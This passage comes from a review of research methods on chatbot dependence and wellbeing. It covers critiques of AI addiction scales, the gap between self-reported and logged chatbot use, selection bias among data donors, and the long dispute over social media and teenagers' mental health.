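Participants may have used that looser sense because of the questionnaire. They first defined AI dependence in their own words and then said whether they identified with it, so the 74 people were not all agreeing to the same thing. To make honest answers easier, the researchers also pointed out that people can be "dependent" on glasses, but this reminded participants of a harmless kind of dependence. The self-description was also a single item, and single answers contain random error. It can't be used as the standard for judging whether the scales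 are correct.

Answers to individual items help decide between the explanations. On the statement about becoming fully absorbed, the median was 3 out of 4 among people who called themselves dependent and 1 among the others. On statements about damaged relationships, lost sleep and difficulty controlling their use, the median in both groups was 1, the strongest disagreement. Most of the 74 people therefore seem to have been heavy, absorbed users who did not report the harms that define an addiction. Some did report losing skills, and Milton and colleagues have a good case for adding items about skill loss to the scales.

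People who described themselves as more dependent tended to score higher on the dependence items that clearly separated the two groups (correlations of 0.39 to 0.50). A scale can be useful for comparing people even if nobody knows what score counts as dependent. This study's totals are hard to compare with published ones because the team removed overlapping items and changed some response formats.

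Self-described dependence was more closely related to how often people used chatbots (0.53) than to how long each session lasted (0.17). If that holds more widely, limits on session length would miss many people who feel dependent but use ChatGPT briefly, many times a day.

Without an agreed cut-off, it is hard to estimate how many people are dependent on AI. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 33% showed addictive patterns. There is no official diagnosis of AI addiction to check these figures against, and moving the cut-off by a point or two could produce a very different percentage from the same answers. Even the range of possible scores can be unclear. Vasiliu gives the total on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale as 11 to 55, but 11 items with four answers each can't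 add up to more than 44.

### Must researchers show harm first?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that researchers should not call chatbot use an addiction without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble carrying on with daily life. In their view, research on ChatGPT had not provided that evidence. They counted at least four ChatGPT addiction scales, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders.

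Those criteria can mean something different when applied to a tool. Tolerance, for example, means needing more of something to get the same effect. In a drinker, it can be a sign that the body has adapted to alcohol, but a programmer who uses Claude more each month may just be finding new uses for it. If researchers count that increase as a symptom, they can find an addiction without asking whether anyone's life has got worse. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

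Vasiliu's attempt to separate the terms shows how difficult that is. In his review, problematic use involves impairment or distress, dependence means a felt need for chatbots that may cause no impairment, and addiction is the most severe of the three. But he also arranges them as a pyramid in which dependence includes problematic use, so dependence would have to involve impairment or distress.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, reply that critics risk leaving people with real problems undiagnosed. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people describing their own addictive chatbot use. Symptoms were mentioned in 197 of these entries, and the most common, in 109, was salience, meaning that chatbots dominated a person's thoughts and behaviour. In 63 entries, chatbot use conflicted with other tasks or normal functioning,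 and in 45, people had been unable to cut down. One person kept deleting an app and downloading it again, and said that only chatting with the AI relieved their stress.

These accounts are good evidence that some people have the kind of trouble that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked researchers to demonstrate. A clinical case described by Vasiliu also supports this. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, and his sleep and work suffered. He spent about two hours a day with them, as long as many people spend watching television, so a survey that asked only about time might not have identified him.

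The Reddit study can't show how common such trouble is, because the team searched for words such as "addiction" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem. It also can't show that chatbots caused it. In 22 of the entries about role-play, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life), and at least one had struggled with it long before using Character.AI. The count of 63 entries that mention conflict may be low, since people writing a post don't work through a list of symptoms.

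The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Shen and colleagues show that harmful cases exist, while Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues object to inferring harm from heavy use. Neither position supports adding up answers on a dependence scale and calling the highest scorers addicts. The experiences described on Reddit would be more useful for writing scale items, such as one about repeatedly deleting and reinstalling an app.

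### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues reworded items from popular social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person, which few people consider an addiction. They then followed the usual steps for validating such a scale with 807 people. The items were statistically consistent with one another, and scores were fairly stable when people answered again four weeks later. Using the same kind of cut-off as social media studies, the team classified 69% of the sample as addicted to their friends.

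The friend scale study was satirical, but it raises a serious problem because a scale for a healthy part of life passed the statistical tests that researchers use to validate addiction scales. The whole field reportedly began as satire too. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg is said to have coined "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995, when he posted mock diagnostic criteria to a psychology bulletin board.

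The LLM-D12's relationship items distinguish harm from ordinary use poorly. If "my best friend" replaced "it", anyone with a good friend would score high, because they would agree that "my best friend helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" and that they share details of their private life. Items about lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down work better, since they would suggest a problem even if the cause were a friend.

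The test has a limit, because what a statement implies depends on its subject. "It helps me feel less alone" is reassuring when said of a friend and alarming when said of whisky. People who worry about AI companions and people who welcome them disagree about which of these a chatbot is more like. A dependence scale built on one of those answers can't settle the question. Researchers would have to follow people who take comfort from chatbots and see what happens to them.

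*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) reanalysed answers from 190,335 school students in 40 countries who had completed the Social Media Disorder Scale. The scale normally gives a single total. The researchers, who included Joël Billieux, one of the critics of "ChatGPT addiction", separated the items on salience and tolerance from the rest, which cover more direct signs of a problem.

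Splitting the scale improved its statistical fit only slightly, but it showed a more important difference between the two parts. The direct signs of a problem were weakly associated with psychological problems, sleep problems and life satisfaction, while salience and tolerance had almost no association with any of them. A student could therefore think about social media a lot and want more of it without being noticeably worse off.

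The result from 13-year-olds on social media may not apply to adults using chatbots, but AI scales contain many similar items. The statement about becoming fully absorbed, which clearly separated Milton's two groups, resembles salience. Salience was the most common symptom in the Reddit study, although Shen and colleagues used a broader definition that included effects on behaviour.

Scales with different names may also measure much the same thing. In research described by the University of Bath, people who scored high on a smartphone addiction scale also tended to score high on a gaming disorder scale, and some technology scales overlapped with measures of wellbeing. Tran and colleagues found that people with higher LLM-D12 scores also scored higher on internet addiction, and took this as a sign that their scale works. The correlation could equally mean that some people are more willing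 than others to describe their technology habits as a problem.

Dagnino and colleagues recommend that new scales measure heavy use separately from impairment or distress. Using existing data, researchers could divide the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into items about absorption and items about harm, leave out any items that resemble symptoms of depression, and test which group is related to loneliness. If only the absorption items were related to loneliness, the scale would provide little evidence that harmful use and loneliness go together.

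## Can people report their own AI use, and which way do their errors push results?

Most surveys about AI and wellbeing ask people to report how often they talk to chatbots, for how long and for what. A dependence scale that separated absorption from harm would still rely on people to describe their own use. Researchers can check these reports against log data, the records of actual use that companies hold and users can donate. They have done this many times for phones and social media, but only a few times for chatbots.

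### Lessons from phones and social media

In an early check described in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, the researcher Junco put monitoring software on the computers of 49 college students for 30 days. The students said they actively used Facebook for an average of 145 minutes a day, but the software recorded 26. They probably overestimated their use, though perhaps by less than those figures suggest, because the software didn't cover their phones.

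Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged digital media use from 47 studies, with about 50,000 people. Self-reports correlated only moderately with logged use, and scores on scales of problematic use correlated with it even less. According to the University of Bath, people's estimates were accurate in only about 5% of the studies. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*, which summarises earlier research, describes over-reporting and under-reporting as about equally common.

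Craig Sewall, who worked on the meta-analysis, had also compared the two kinds of measure in his own research. He reported in Medical Xpress (2021) that the link between technology use and mental health was stronger when people estimated their use than when a tool such as Apple's Screen Time recorded it. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, most studies that link heavier screen time to lower wellbeing use self-reports, while studies with device records typically find little or no correlation.

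These results come from earlier studies of phone use. People often pick up their phones without thinking, but a chatbot conversation requires typing or speaking, which could make it easier to remember.

### What chatbot users misreport

Evidence so far suggests that people misremember what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank how often they had used AI in eight roles. In four of the roles, which the researchers call using AI as an oracle, the user hands over a judgment or decision, such as what a friend's text message means or whether to take a job. In the other four, the user asks for help in working something out, such as a list of options. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, and an AI model assigned each message to one of the roles or to none.

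Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants also underreported oracle roles more often than other roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. As a group, participants ranked asking AI to decide for them third, although it was the most common role. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgment second, but it was second to last in actual use.

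Some of this gap may come from the categories rather than from memory. The AI model counted "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" as a request for a verdict, and "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" as a request for perspectives. Few people would phrase a question the second way, even if they wanted perspectives. Two experts who labelled a sample of messages agreed with the model on 72% and 74% of them. After seeing charts of their use, 92% of participants agreed the report was accurate, but people readily accept an official-looking analysis of themselves.

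In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. This gap is between a preference and later behaviour. People who underestimate how much they will use AI might still report accurately how much they used it yesterday.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap among people who take paid surveys on Prolific. The researchers asked 504 people whether they had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. In the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, they found that 68.4% had done so at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed, which could explain part of the gap. But if the weekly users in the survey had used AI for studies at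 the same 68.4% rate, and nobody else had, the overall figure would still be 43%, nearly four times what people reported.

Forgetting is a more likely explanation than embarrassment. Sehgal and colleagues gave another 1,996 people lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person had used AI. This method produced an estimate of 14.2%, not clearly higher than the direct question did. The 408 workers had completed about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who consulted ChatGPT during one of them could easily forget it or not think it counted. But because each person had so many submissions, a few mistakes by the AI model that classified them could also have inflated the 68.4%.

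Voncken (2025), in the master's thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, was more positive, concluding that surveys give a workable picture of how much people use ChatGPT. Voncken compared a group of survey respondents with a group of donors, without linking individuals. This comparison can show whether the average is about right, but it can't show whether the people who report the most use are the ones who use ChatGPT most. A correlation with wellbeing depends on that ranking.

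Researchers can make the question easier to answer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asks people to look over their chat history from the past month before they estimate how many messages they send per day. This should help anyone who looks, but the highest option is "More than 20", so someone who sends 25 messages a day gets the same score as someone who sends 300.

### How error moves a correlation

Errors in reported use can make the link between chatbot use and loneliness look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a survey measures use (*x*) and loneliness (*y*), with both scores rescaled to have a variance of 1. Each score is the sum of a true part and an error. If the use score has reliability *Rx*, the true part accounts for *Rx* of the variance and the error for 1 − *Rx*, so their standard deviations are √*Rx* and √(1 − *Rx*). The same applies to the loneliness score, with reliability *Ry*.

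The correlation between two rescaled scores is the average of their products. Multiplying (true *x* + error *x*) by (true *y* + error *y*) gives four terms. Two of them pair the error in one score with the true part of the other, and these average zero if the errors have nothing to do with people's real use or loneliness. The remaining two terms give the formula:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(*Rx* × *Ry*) + error correlation × √((1 − *Rx*) × (1 − *Ry*))

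The first term shrinks the true correlation, because no reliability is above 1. The second adds a correlation that comes entirely from the errors.

For example, *Rx* might be 0.50 and *Ry* 0.74. The value for *Ry* matches the retest correlation that Maher and colleagues found for "I often feel lonely". The value for *Rx* is an assumption, and may be too high. It implies that self-reports would correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with a perfect log. If they correlated at only 0.40, *Rx* would be 0.16.

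With these reliabilities, the first multiplier is √0.37, or about 0.61, and the second is √0.13, or about 0.36. The table shows what a researcher would observe in four cases.

| True correlation | Correlation between errors | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.01 |

In the first case, heavier users really are lonelier, and random error weakens the observed correlation. In the second, use and loneliness are unrelated, and the errors produce the whole correlation. A researcher who sees 0.12 or 0.11 can't tell which case applies. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two cases would produce the same observed value if the errors correlated at about 0.34.

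Shared-method bias arises when the errors in two self-reported measures rise and fall together. Someone who fills in a survey on a bad evening may overstate both their hours with a chatbot and how lonely they usually feel. Agreement bias raises both scores, and a person who likes to appear self-sufficient will score lower on both. Overlapping items, like those in some dependence scales, add to the bias.

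"Error" in the formula has to include everything in a score other than the construct, but a retest correlation misses errors that people repeat. If a man understates his loneliness by the same amount each time, his answers look perfectly reliable. The 0.74 may therefore be too high, which would leave more room for shared errors.

### Do poor measures hide harm or invent it?

Some researchers argue that poor measures of technology use hide harm, because random error weakens any real link, while others argue that poor measures exaggerate harm. Parry and colleagues took the second view in a statement that Technology Networks published as *95% of Screen Time Studies Estimate Usage Inaccurately, Says Review*. They hoped their work would start "correcting the narrative" about technology. The University of Bath went further in its announcement, calling warnings about screen time ill-founded.

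Errors in self-reported use can push results either way, and inaccuracy alone doesn't show which. If everyone reported half their real screen time, the averages would be half their true values, but the correlation with loneliness would not change. Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues note that self-reports of social media use remain informative if their errors are not systematic, but that systematic errors can bias the link with other variables. The finding that few studies produced accurate estimates is therefore weak evidence that screen time is harmless.

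Sewall's comparison is better evidence for exaggeration. If people's errors were purely random, their estimates should have had a weaker link with mental health than the device records did, but he found a stronger one. Errors related to people's mental health would explain this, but so would gaps in the device records, if the use they missed was the part most closely linked to distress.

*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a later study of 495 adolescents, found more mixed results. On average, an app recorded 1.64 hours of social media use a day, and the teenagers reported 1.63 hours after the tracking period. Reported and logged use had nearly the same association with externalizing symptoms such as aggression (0.06 and 0.07), but reported use had a much stronger association with social media addiction (0.15 against 0.06). Shared-method bias would produce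 this pattern, since addiction scores also come from questionnaires about people's own habits. Only the teenagers' reports about the past year were associated with internalizing symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, and that association was tiny (0.05).

The formula also assumes that errors in reported use are unrelated to how lonely people really are. Research summarised in the Singaporean study found larger errors among people who were more depressed or lonely. Larger errors in both directions would mostly add noise, but if lonely people tended to overestimate their use, the errors would raise the observed correlation between loneliness and use. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.15 between true loneliness and the error in reported use would add about 0.09. If lonely people instead understated their chatbot use to the same degree out of embarrassment, the observed correlation would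 fall by about 0.09, and a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.03.

The evidence suggests that people exaggerate their phone use rather than conceal it. It is too early to say which they do with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that people under-reported seeking judgments from AI, but did not measure whether lonelier people under-reported it more. Zhang and colleagues compared survey and chat measures of companionship, but the two captured different things, so the comparison can't settle the question either.

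Measuring use with logs would make it much easier to distinguish the two cases. Suppose a log has a reliability of 0.95 and its errors are unrelated to errors in the loneliness answers. A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear as about 0.17, and a true correlation of zero would appear as zero. But such a study would need far more than the 52 donors Cheng and colleagues had.

### What logs leave out

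A log covers one service, and many people use several. Among the ChatGPT users who donated their histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. If someone uses ChatGPT for work and confides in a Replika partner, a study based on those histories would count them as a purely practical user.

Logs also don't record time in the way people experience it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 donors. The conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average but contained only about six exchanges, presumably because many donors came back to old conversations days later and the time in between was counted. A researcher who wants to measure minutes of use has to decide how long a pause ends a session, but ten minutes spent thinking about a reply look the same in the log as ten minutes spent doing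 something else.

The way researchers obtain the logs also matters. WildChat, a large public collection, comes from a free service whose users knew that others would see their conversations. Karnam and colleagues argue that this may have changed what people wrote. The people who donated logs to their study had written most of their messages before anyone asked for them. Among similarly active users, WildChat conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, less than half the average for donated conversations. People may have avoided long or personal conversations on WildChat, or used it for different tasks.

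Even when AI use is fully logged, the same bias can affect the measures of both use and wellbeing. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire, to 187,093 ChatGPT conversations. Counting messages or late-night sessions from the logs avoids relying on questionnaires for both use and depression. But the study also examines what people disclosed in their chats. A person who is open about distress may write about it to ChatGPT and also report it on the questionnaire, while an equally depressed but more reserved person does neither. The two measures would then agree partly because both depend on candour. The study also cautions that predictions from people's language may be too weak to justify screening private chats for depression.

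### Who agrees to donate

People who donate their data differ from other users, partly because researchers select them and partly because they volunteer. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their donors were 61% male, and only 1.3% were 65 or older. The table shows how many people agreed to share data in three other studies.

| Study | People who could have shared | People who did |
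|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI chats | 1,131 who completed the survey | 237 (21%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, labels from ChatGPT or Claude chats | 139 who met the criteria | 52 (37%) |
| Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific records | 767 who had already donated ChatGPT histories | 425 (55%) |

Cheng and colleagues started with 932 people, but most did not qualify because they used AI too little or for purposes that weren't personal enough. These criteria make sense for studying personal use, but they also remove the light users whom a wellbeing study would want to compare with heavy users.

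Zhang and colleagues published the most useful information about donors, because everyone in their sample had answered the same survey. However, their paper contradicts itself about heavy users. They write in the text that donors used chatbots more intensively than other participants, but in the caption to the results table they write that more intensive users were less likely to donate. The table supports the caption. The coefficient for intensity is −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38), so each additional unit of intensity was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. This estimate adjusts for the other characteristics in the table, and a simple comparison of averages could differ, but the text cites the same table.

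People more willing to tell chatbots personal things were more likely to donate their chats, with odds about 46% higher per unit, while people with higher wellbeing were less likely to, with odds about 17% lower per unit. The donated chats therefore probably contain more confiding and more distress than the chats of comparable users who didn't donate. But participants could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages, which may have had the opposite effect.

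The team tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results. But the published equation for donating includes only gender, age, relationship status and length of use. It leaves out intensity and self-disclosure, which had the clearest links with donating. Wellbeing is the outcome, so it could not be added to the equation directly, and the model accounts for it indirectly, under assumptions that are hard to check.

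This kind of selection affects averages more than correlations. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rough calculation from the donation table suggests that selection on intensity and wellbeing would lower the link between them by only about 0.03 among donors. That is far too small to explain why each unit of intensity was associated with 0.27 higher wellbeing in the full sample but 0.08 lower wellbeing in the chat-log model. Selection on things the survey didn't measure could have a larger effect.

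Sehgal and colleagues found that people who refused to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. This is only partly reassuring, because everyone in that comparison had already donated a chat history, so it can't show how donors differ from people who never share their chats.

### Surveys answered with AI

Some people now use a chatbot to answer the survey itself. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. Fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older website for paid online tasks. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that these participants had used AI, and pasted text can have other sources. When they asked a separate group on Prolific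 not to use AI, they detected no AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in 1.0% of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies. They looked only at ChatGPT, so the true figure could be higher, but they also chose people who used it every week, which would raise their estimate. Five percent of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Wellbeing scales usually use ratings, and Prolific's own AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

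AI help with responses can shrink or inflate estimates. In one simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, AI help with 10% of responses reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In another, help with 4.4% of responses inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

Research on chatbots faces an extra risk because the people who use ChatGPT most are the most likely to use it to answer surveys. Each standard deviation of additional daily use roughly doubled the odds that a submission involved AI help. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that AI-written answers tend to be more positive than people's own, so heavy users could appear happier than they are. At rates like those on Prolific, this would hardly matter. If AI answered for 2% of heavy users and 1% of light users, and raised each affected wellbeing score by a full standard deviation, the gap between the groups would change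 by 0.01 standard deviations. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the gap would change by 0.40, enough to hide a real difference in wellbeing.

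## Why has research on social media and wellbeing disagreed for so long?

Researchers had argued about social media for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, partly because reports of screen time were inaccurate. Two groups of psychologists analysed the same three surveys of teenagers and reached opposite conclusions. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that technology use was about as closely linked to lower wellbeing as eating potatoes was. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their co-authors later found that, among girls, social media use was more strongly linked to poor mental health than binge drinking was. Most of the disagreement comes from which survey questions each group used and how it combined them.

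### Running every defensible analysis

The data came from two American surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, and from Britain's Millennium Cohort Study. Together they cover 355,358 teenagers. The surveys also ask about topics such as diet and drug use, so a researcher has to decide which questions to use as measures of wellbeing and technology use, and what to hold constant. In samples this large, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so many different combinations can give a publishable result.

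Orben and Przybylski used specification-curve analysis, in which researchers run every analysis they could reasonably defend and report all the results. The method's inventors had tried it on a published claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most of the results pointed the same way as the published claim, but few were statistically significant, and the full set of results looked much like what they would expect if names made no difference.

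In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben began by listing the choices a researcher could make. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey has five questions about hopelessness and suicide, and a researcher can use any one of them or average any group, which gives 31 options. There are three options for technology use (electronic devices, television or the average of the two), two ways of scoring the wellbeing answers, and a choice of whether to include control variables. That gives 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 possible analyses. Monitoring the Future allowed 40,966 analyses. The British survey allowed 603,979,752 because it has 24 wellbeing questions for teenagers and 25 for their parents or other carers. Orben therefore ran only 20,004 of the analyses possible with the British survey.

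Each analysis produced a coefficient, β, which is how many standard deviations higher or lower wellbeing is when technology use is one standard deviation higher. Orben plotted the coefficients from most negative to most positive above a chart of the choices behind each one, to show which choices went with which results. She then checked whether chance could explain the pattern. From each survey she made 500 artificial samples in which technology use and wellbeing were unrelated, and reran all the analyses on them. None of the artificial samples had a median coefficient as large as the real one.

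The link was therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. The median β was −0.035 in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, −0.032 in the British survey and −0.005 in Monitoring the Future. Orben and Przybylski concluded that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which was probably too little to justify a change in policy. The 0.4% is the median for the British survey, the highest of the three surveys' medians. The median was 0.9% among the British analyses that used only hours on social media.

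The potato comparison comes from a last step, in which Orben ran the same analyses for other parts of teenagers' lives. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the median was −0.049 for average technology use, −0.042 for eating potatoes and −0.212 for being bullied. These comparisons help readers picture the size of a correlation, but they are weak evidence of harm. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a median of −0.182, about 30 times the figure for technology. Unhappy teenagers may simply listen to more music, so this difference doesn't show that music is 30 times as harmful.

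### What Twenge and Haidt changed

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* that the potato result understated the harm. In 2022, a team that included Twenge and Haidt ran specification curves on the same three datasets. They first reproduced the original results, then made four changes. They analysed social media separately from television and other screen time, and girls separately from boys. They left out control variables that might be consequences of technology use. They gave each wellbeing scale equal weight, so that a scale with many subscales would not dominate the results.

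| Data | Median β, all technology | Median β, social media only |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | −0.035 | No separate question |
| Monitoring the Future | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | −0.032 | −0.056 |
| 2022 re-analysis, girls only | | −0.11 to −0.24 |

The first three rows, which are Orben's own figures, show that separating social media from other technology explains only part of the gap. In the two surveys where she could separate the two, doing so accounts for between a quarter and a third of the gap, even when measured against the weakest result for girls. The other three changes must account for the rest.

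The choice of controls probably matters a great deal. In the British data, the median was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. Orben's controls included how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school. If poor family relationships make teenagers unhappy and also lead them to spend more time online, a researcher should control for those relationships. But if time on Instagram causes arguments at home, controlling for family closeness hides part of the harm. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* makes the same objection to controlling for attitudes to school and physical activity. A cross-sectional survey can't show which account is right, and both may be partly true.

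The results also depend on who rates the teenager's wellbeing. When teenagers rated their own, the British median was −0.046, but when carers rated it, the median was almost zero. Orben suggests that shared-method bias may explain this, since the teenagers also reported their own technology use. Carers may also fail to notice that a child is miserable. About half of the 20,004 British analyses used carers' answers, which pulled the overall median towards zero. A different share would have produced a different overall median from the same answers.

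The main weakness of a specification curve is that its median counts every analysis equally, including those that use a poor measure. The curve does show how much the choices matter, which a single analysis can't do. It is best to use the curve to see how much results vary, and to argue about the individual choices.

Orben also used the method to check an earlier paper by Twenge and colleagues. For social media, the questions they combined in 2017 gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives. For reading news online, their result was near the middle. The 2022 result for girls isn't an entirely fresh test either, because Twenge's concerns came partly from the American surveys. The British survey wasn't part of that earlier work, so a strong result there would count for more.

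### What does a small average mean?

The two sides also describe the same data in different ways. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), a reply to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, reported that heavy users of social media were twice as likely as light users to be depressed. The same data can show both a doubling, which sounds alarming, and an association that explains 1% or 2% of the variation, which sounds trivial.

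Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 girls are heavy users and that 24% of them are depressed, compared with 12% of the other 800. The correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.14, so heavy use explains less than 2% of the variation in depression. Most of the depressed girls are not heavy users, so heavy use is a poor guide to who is depressed. But if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 24 of the 144 cases of depression, and a doctor or a school would want to prevent those 24.

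*Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers often shrink such a link by "blending" different activities, outcomes and groups of people. The same invented example shows how quickly this can happen:

| Analysis | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Heavy social media use and depression, girls only | 0.14 |
| Add 1,000 boys who show no link | 0.07 |
| Average social media use with an unrelated activity | 0.05 |
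| Average depression with an unrelated outcome | 0.03 |

The last figure is about the size of Orben and Przybylski's largest median. Real data are less tidy, since boys may show some link and television isn't completely unrelated to mood. Combining different outcomes may also explain why published averages differ. Hall (2024), in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, cites a meta-analysis of 226 studies that found an average correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing. Meta-analyses of depression alone have found correlations of 0.11 to 0.17.

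In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject the criticism of blending for three of their own papers on internet and Facebook adoption around the world. They say they estimated a separate association for each country, analysed each technology separately, and never set out to study teenage girls on social media. This is a fair defence, but it also means we can't learn much about those girls from the papers. The youngest age group in the Facebook data, for example, was 13 to 34.

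An average can also hide differences between people. Hall describes the effects of social media as negligible for most users but varying from person to person. If leaving a platform improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations on average, everyone might have gained a little, or one person in ten might have gained 0.6 while the rest gained nothing. Only the second case would justify looking for the people at risk.

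Haidt raises a different objection on his blog After Babel, arguing that social media can harm teenagers who don't use it. If a girl's friends all spend their evenings on Instagram, she may be lonely whether she joins them or not, and quitting alone could make things worse. Comparing users with non-users would then miss much of the harm, because both groups have suffered it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because if it is right, the usual comparisons will show little difference.

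Some evidence comes from whole communities. Economists studied Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that the site worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the result may not apply to the current product.

### What happens when people cut down

Experiments avoid the argument about control variables because researchers randomly assign who stops using social media. The largest experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to deactivate for just the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media. This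 reduced the risk of demand characteristics, which are cues that reveal what researchers expect to find and so influence participants' answers.

Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. A combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. On the original five-point scale, the average improvement was equivalent to about 4% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large.

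Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111). This fits the concern about girls, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance, and the study included nobody under 18. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

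Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, and the results differed from those of the experiment in directions they could not predict. A survey correlation may therefore be too high or too low, and neither side in the dispute can assume that the error favours it.

Smaller trials have found much larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants, three-quarters of them female, with an average age of 24. Using social media less, or not at all, reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations after adjustment for unpublished results (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). Hall, by contrast, cites a review of 20 "digital detox" studies, most of which found no effect or mixed effects.

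These two summaries conflict less than they seem to. The trials that May and colleagues pooled had about 150 participants each. If the true effect were 0.25, a trial of that size would find a statistically significant benefit only about a third of the time. Most such trials would therefore report no clear effect even if cutting down worked, and a reviewer who counted the successes could wrongly conclude that it didn't.

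Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the pooled trials and the Facebook experiment, where the improvement on the depression question alone was only 0.039. The studies differed in several ways that could matter:

- Allcott and colleagues asked one question about feeling depressed, while the smaller trials mostly used longer depression scales.
- Some of the smaller trials covered several platforms, which makes it harder for people to switch from one to another.
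- People in a small trial who go without social media usually know that the researchers hope they will feel better, and the comparison group carries on as normal.

Meta-analyses also differ in which trials they include. May and colleagues left out six trials because the published reports lacked the necessary data and the trial researchers did not supply it. They criticise an earlier meta-analysis of three trials for using one trial's depression scores from the start, the only ones it had reported, as if they came from the end.

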